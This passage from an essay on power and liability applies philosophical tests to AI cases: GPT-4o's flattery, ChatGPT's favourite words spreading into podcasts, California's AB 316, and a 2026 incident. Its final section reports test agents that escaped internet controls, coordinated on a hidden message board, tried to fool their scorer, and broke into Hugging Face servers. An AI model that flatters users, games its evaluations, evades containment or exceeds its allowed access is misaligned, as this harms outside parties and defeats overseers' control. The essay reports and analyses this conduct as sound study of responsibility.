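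This reply still requires a specific warning for foreseeability. "The model may misbehave" is too vague to count, but "we won't be able to correct or withdraw this model" is quite specific, and the developer can respond to it by delaying the release, keeping a way to switch the model off, or starting with a few hundred volunteers.

The reply shows that the developer exercised power by imposing a risk, but not that every later effect was an exercise of power. If the Spanish company had released its chatbot with no means of correcting it, students could object to that decision, but their shyness would still have been unforeseeable. The reply also doesn't apply to a developer whose model was stolen, because the developer never decided to release it. The thief made that decision, so the power is his, although the developer may have been careless about security.

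Gradual loss of control is harder to judge. Suppose a hospital lets a program suggest which patients should have beds, then lets it decide at night, then at weekends. After six years the program decides everything, and nobody on the staff remembers how to do the job by hand. The managers did not give up control on any single day, but they decided on each step, and each time they could have kept some nurses in practice. They can still switch the program off today if they accept that patients will wait in corridors for a month. Whether such a disruptive option still counts as control is a matter of judgment, as it was for Steinbeck's driver.

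Lazar expects something like this on a larger scale. He thinks that if people come to rely on vast models that nobody understands, power will increasingly lie with the systems rather than with those who deploy them. If that happened, the deployers would have lost power, and a judge shouldn't pretend otherwise just to hold someone liable. But the deployers would still be responsible for how they lost it, just as a drunk driver who can't steer properly is to blame for drinking before he drove.

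### California's rule on autonomous AI

In court, a company might try to benefit from the paradox by arguing that its AI acted by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which adds section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

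The rule removes one defence but does not make anyone liable. A person who sues must still prove her case, which in California often means showing that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. If the Spanish company faced a claim, it couldn't argue that the chatbot had acted on its own initiative, but it could argue that nobody had any reason to expect shy students.

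Part of the paradox remains in that second argument. A developer can't use its system's autonomy as a defence, but it may be able to argue that the system was too unpredictable for anyone to have foreseen what it did. Whether this works will depend on what the courts expect a developer to foresee. Unpredictability will help the defence if they ask about the particular harm, but weaken it if they ask whether the developer could have foreseen that it would be unable to correct the system.

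A legislature can hold companies responsible for what their AI does without deciding whether the AI has power of its own, so the bill should not be treated as a theory of power. The bill also covers anyone who "used" the AI, which could include a florist who had it write one email and has hardly any power over anybody. It also deals only with harm, although power can have good effects too.

The bill is relevant to domination because people who can sue a company have some power over it. Maas says that liability rules in general shift some power from those who shape a system to those it affects, but that legal liability alone isn't enough. Liability usually applies after the damage is done, and it gives people no say in how a company designs its product. A student who has merely grown shy of waiters has probably suffered nothing that a court would compensate, so the new rule is unlikely to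 give her any power over the company.

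## Choosing a test and applying it to three cases

The will, foreseeability and ability tests can lead to different verdicts on the same effect, so anyone applying them needs a reason to prefer one. Morriss suggests looking for that reason by asking what we need a concept of power for. Lukes writes on page 65 that he could find no other author who had addressed this question. Morriss answers that we talk about power for practical, moral and evaluative purposes.

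### Why people ask who has power

A tenant whose boiler breaks has a practical purpose in asking who has power. She wants to know who can get it mended, and that may be the landlord's brother-in-law, who has no official position. Morriss cites Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. People also want to know whom to avoid. Lukes adds that it helps to know what somebody might do under pressure or when behaving irrationally, which we can't learn from a list of official powers.

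The moral purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible. A lack of power is often an excuse, but having power is not enough to deserve blame. According to Morriss, we praise or blame people for what they did or failed to do, not for their powers. Lukes says in his dialogue with Hayward that moral judgments of this kind tend to concern the past, while political ones also concern the future. Members of parliament who question a railway company after a crash want to know who ignored the faulty signal, and also who can replace it.

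The evaluative purpose is to judge a whole social arrangement. Morriss separates two complaints people can have about such an arrangement. They may lack the power to meet their own needs, or they may be in somebody else's power. A crofter alone on a poor island who can't get a bad tooth pulled has only the first complaint, because the crofter is in nobody's power. A live-in servant who needs her employer's permission to leave the house has the second, even if she can see an excellent dentist.

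### Harm that nobody intended or foresaw

Morriss claims that if people are powerless because of how their society works, that alone is reason to condemn the society, and a critic does not have to show that anybody intended or foresaw the harm. Suppose four bus companies each drop an evening route that loses money, and people without cars can no longer get to evening classes. No company knew what the others were planning. On Morriss's view, we can call this a bad way to run buses without showing that anyone is to blame.

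Lukes partly agrees, and warns against the "paranoid fallacy" of assuming that whenever people lack power, the powerful must have arranged it. But he denies that we can separate the two complaints as sharply as Morriss does. He first points out that people are often powerless because of what others deliberately do, as when landlords refuse black tenants. That is true, but Morriss can accept it, because he says only that a critic need not prove deliberate action in every case.

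Lukes's other argument is better. He suggests that we call powerlessness an injustice, rather than bad luck, when we believe that somebody could reduce it. If a storm stops all boats to an island, the islanders are unlucky, but the people without evening buses have a complaint because the county council could pay for a late service.

This shows that criticism of an arrangement usually implies that somebody could change it, but not that whoever could change it has already exercised power. A council that first learns about the buses tonight has not yet exercised power over the people at the bus stop, though it will have if it does nothing for a year. We can therefore accept Morriss's claim about the arrangement and use Lukes's argument to work out who should act. Hayward would include the bus companies among those who should act, even though none of them is to blame, because their decisions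 together created the problem.

### Matching the test to the purpose

For practical purposes, what somebody can do matters more than what they have done. When looking back, Abizadeh asks whether the agent favoured the outcome; when looking ahead, he asks whether the outcome would come about if the agent *came* to favour it. A small firm thinking of building a product on someone else's chatbot needs to ask the second question, because it wants to know what the developer could do to the product next year. This question is the first half of the ability test, and the firm can answer it without deciding whether any past effect was an exercise of power. It should still study the developer's accidents, because a careless developer is worth avoiding even if it means well.

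For the moral purpose, we need a test of what people did. Lukes designed the foreseeability test for this, and it works well when a judge has to decide who must answer for a harm or pay for it. The will test can then help her decide how much blame is due, since a company that sells flattery deserves more blame than one that overlooked it. But some people want to ask Lazar's question, which is by what right a company did something to them. The ability test is better for that, because it determines whether the company was using its power on them.

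None of these tests is necessary for the evaluative purpose. Abizadeh mentions John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill had that power whether or not he wanted it, and he couldn't get rid of it without a change in the law. A critic of Victorian marriage did not have to prove that Mill had ever used it. Similarly, someone who thinks too few companies shape what people read can argue from the power those companies hold, without showing that any particular effect was an exercise of it.

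Morriss thinks that many disputes about power dissolve once we see that each side is right for a different purpose. He observes that the CIA wants to know different things about a society from a democrat who worries about how it is run. Lukes accepts this but thinks that some disputes survive, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree, for moral and political reasons, about where power lies. For example, two judges may share the moral purpose of deciding whom to hold responsible for a chatbot's flattery and still disagree about whether carelessness counts as an exercise of power.

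Morriss (2006) raises an objection that would help the second judge. *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, a reply to Lukes's enlarged book, concludes that Lukes could rescue his argument by realising that he was "not, in fact, using a concept of power at all". Morriss was criticising Lukes's theory as a whole, but the objection fits the foreseeability test in particular. The test counts the driver with the phone as exercising power over the cyclist, which makes it look more like a test of responsibility. If so, a judge with a moral purpose loses very little by leaving out the word "power", because she can still report that the company could have known about the effect and must answer for it.

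An accused company will prefer the will test, and its accusers will prefer a test that the company fails. Before looking at the evidence, the judge can guard against being swayed by either side by writing down what she intends to do with the answer. To order compensation, she needs to know what the company could have foreseen, and to decide whether it needed users' permission, she needs to know what it was using its power to do.

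### The verdicts

The table applies the tests to the GPT-4o update, the spread into human speech of words ChatGPT uses unusually often, and a break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026. Each box shows whether, under the given test, the controllers exercised power by causing the effect.

| Case | Will test | Foreseeability test | Ability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | No | Probably | Yes |
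| ChatGPT's words in human speech, from late 2022 | No | No; the effect was hard to expect at first and looks too slight to count | Possibly over ChatGPT's users, but not over people who caught the words from others |
| The intrusion into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | Yes | Not on the published evidence |

The will test gives the same result for each of these cases, although they differ greatly in how much harm occurred and how much warning the company had.

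### GPT-4o's flattery

The verdict under the foreseeability test is only "probably" because nobody has published what a flattery test would have shown before the release. If OpenAI still has the old models, it could easily settle this by running a flattery test that existed before 24 April 2025 on the late March and April versions. If the two scored about the same, the verdict would change to "no", because testing before the release would have shown OpenAI nothing new.

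The verdict under the ability test depends on the update's purpose. OpenAI meant the update to change how ChatGPT talks to people, and it did, though not in the way the company wanted. If engineers had instead damaged the model's personality by mistake while trying to make the servers faster, the verdict would be "no". Users would have read the same flattery, but OpenAI would not have been using its power over their conversations.

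Under the will test, we still need to know whether the managers chose flattery as a means of bringing people back. Abizadeh would require less, though his account probably clears OpenAI. It could be enough that the people who approved the update liked the gushing answers themselves, and not just the ratings they earned, as part of a general wish for a chatbot that people warm to. Minutes of the release meeting might show whether they did.

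### ChatGPT's favourite words

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words far more often than people do, especially "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) investigated whether people had started to say these words themselves in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. Speech is better evidence of this than writing, because a student can paste "delve" into an essay without adopting it, while someone chatting on a podcast has to come up with the word unaided.

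To identify the words, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit texts that people had written without ChatGPT, including scientific abstracts, emails and school essays, and measured which words became more common. Their first podcast collection ended in late 2024. The latest version of the study uses 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation, drawn from about 1.4 million English-language episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. A program picked out the unscripted conversations by their sound, and its classifications matched human listeners' judgments about 90 per cent of the time.

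They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. For each favoured word, they built a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that its frequency rose and fell with that of the favoured word in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of ChatGPT's effect. Lukes asks for this kind of comparison when there is no open conflict to show what people would otherwise have done.

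Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes contained "delve" than the stand-in predicted (95 per cent confidence interval 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was 32 per cent for education and 31 per cent for business, though the education result could more easily be chance. It was only 9 per cent in a general sample, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly rarer than predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and 8 became less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using false, earlier release dates, they found no such rise.

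Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell as more people came to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. By the last six months of the data, it was 15 per cent below the stand-in in science and technology and 35 per cent below it in the general sample. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people pick up words from a chatbot without realising it, but not how long they keep using them, because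 it ended the same day.

Saying "delve" instead of "explore" does not harm a podcaster's interests, so Lukes would set the change aside as trivial. Yakura and colleagues suggest two ways it might matter. One is stigma, because listeners may take "delve" as a sign of low skill or uncritical reliance on AI. That could hurt a Nigerian applicant who has said "delve" since school, or someone who learned formal English with a chatbot's help. The drop in the word's use suggests that people are avoiding it, but the study did not measure whether using it harmed anyone.

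The other worry is that everyone will come to sound the same. The evidence for this is weaker than the rise of "delve" suggests, because words that ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become correspondingly rarer in speech. People seem to have added a few words without giving up the ones they had. The researchers worry more that attitudes and ways of thinking could spread in the same way, which they present as an open question.

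Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI wanted podcasters to say "delve", so the effect fails the will test. Later models use the word much less, and in editing tests they now use it less than people do. If a document showed that a developer wanted a word to spread, the effect would pass the test. This could easily happen with a brand name, for example if a vacuum-cleaner company paid a developer to have its chatbot say the company's name instead of "vacuum".

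Under the foreseeability test, OpenAI had a weak reason in 2022 to look for an effect on how people speak. Psychologists already knew that people borrow words from those they talk to, and a small experiment could have shown that they also borrow them from a chatbot. But before the release OpenAI had no particular reason to expect an effect large enough to detect in podcasts, and within two months ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Since 2024 every developer has been able to read about the effect, so foreseeability no longer prevents later effects from counting as an exercise of power, but their small size still does. The verdict would change if someone showed that chatbots pass on contempt for a minority as easily as they pass on "meticulous".

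The ability test is the hardest to apply here. OpenAI can clearly change which words ChatGPT tends to use, and it used its power over how ChatGPT talks when it released the early models. A user who picked up "delve" from ChatGPT was subject to that power, as in the flattery case, though less was at stake. A colleague who picked it up from her was not subject to it, just as the wife who had to take the bus to work was not subject to OpenAI's power over her husband's conversations. The podcast data don't show which speakers used ChatGPT. A study that linked people's speech to their use of chatbots could show how much of the rise came from users and how much from non-users.

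Someone who hears thousands of strangers adopt a company's vocabulary may feel that no verdict on "delve" settles the matter. The change is hard to dismiss as fate in Mills's sense, because for about 18 months most users of such chatbots talked to a single model from a single company. The evaluative purpose suits this unease better, because it lets one object to a few firms being able to change how people speak, even if none has yet tried. The experiment shows how little effort it would take to do so deliberately.

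### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people. Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

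OpenAI was testing this system, which was not in public use. It had no deployer in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI was its only controller, and the company that suffered the break-in was not a customer. A test does not seem to deserve more leniency than a product here, because OpenAI could have paused these tests without taking a service away from anyone, and people expect a laboratory to contain its experiments.

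The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some joined despite recognising that it was outside their task. The agents seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

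METR did not check OpenAI's account of the incident. It also left out the earlier episodes in training and the company's response, and it relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts. We therefore have only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew and when. But much of that account embarrasses the company, which is a reason to believe it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions "that no human directed". If that is right, the intrusion fails the will test, although OpenAI did want its agents to break into something. An instructor who wants apprentice locksmiths to open the locks on the bench does not thereby want them to open the house next door. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with the system to get their answers, which may have made the July behaviour more likely. As with GPT-4o, the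 fact that training rewarded a behaviour does not prove that anyone wanted it.

The verdict would change if somebody at OpenAI had noticed the agents inside Hugging Face's systems and let them continue in order to see how far they could get, because the intrusion would then have been a deliberate way of measuring the models. OpenAI says it noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

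The foreseeability test gives its clearest "yes" here. The date to fix is 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after an interruption. By then, according to its technical report, OpenAI had received these warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June a security alarm led staff to agents that were using the board to move around the company's research network. The staff on call decided that the test did not have to stop.
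- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a service that many of the company's experiments shared. They shut it down and repaired the weaknesses they knew of.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. That doesn't help OpenAI under this test, because they could have found out by asking colleagues. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But its staff had seen those signals at the time, so "hindsight" understates what they knew.

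OpenAI didn't have to predict which company its agents would attack, just as the nursery staff didn't have to predict which vehicle would hit the child. So it isn't enough for OpenAI to reply that it had warning only of agents leaving their test environment, not of an attack on another company. OpenAI could also have found a more specific warning in its own records. Its investigators later established that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials without permission in May, in work unrelated to the July tests.

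It is less certain what OpenAI's monitoring would have caught. The company says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the intrusion as unsafe, but it had switched some safeguards off to measure what the models could do. It also traced the growth of bad behaviour during training with monitors it had improved after the incident, so those results don't show what it could have detected in June. This uncertainty doesn't affect the verdict, which would change only if the May and June warnings were much vaguer than OpenAI has described. The company has no obvious reason to overstate how clear they were, since clearer warnings make it look more negligent.

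According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. A judge deciding who should answer for this damage needs the result of the foreseeability test. The ability test gives a different result. OpenAI was using its power over its own agents to find out what they could do. It wasn't doing anything *to* Hugging Face, just as the driver with the phone wasn't doing anything to the cyclist. Hugging Face can demand compensation and safer tests, but it can't yet say that OpenAI used its power on it. It can still object that OpenAI was free to run such risky tests without consulting the companies they endangered.

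That verdict could change depending on what whoever restarted the tests on 7 July knew. If that person knew that agents had been reaching the internet without permission, they decided to expose outsiders to the agents, as the haulier does when he reads the letter about the cracked cottage and keeps his route. They made no such decision if they believed that the repairs had closed every way out. In August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the intrusion, and other states asked it to preserve its internal documents, so what the person knew may still become public.
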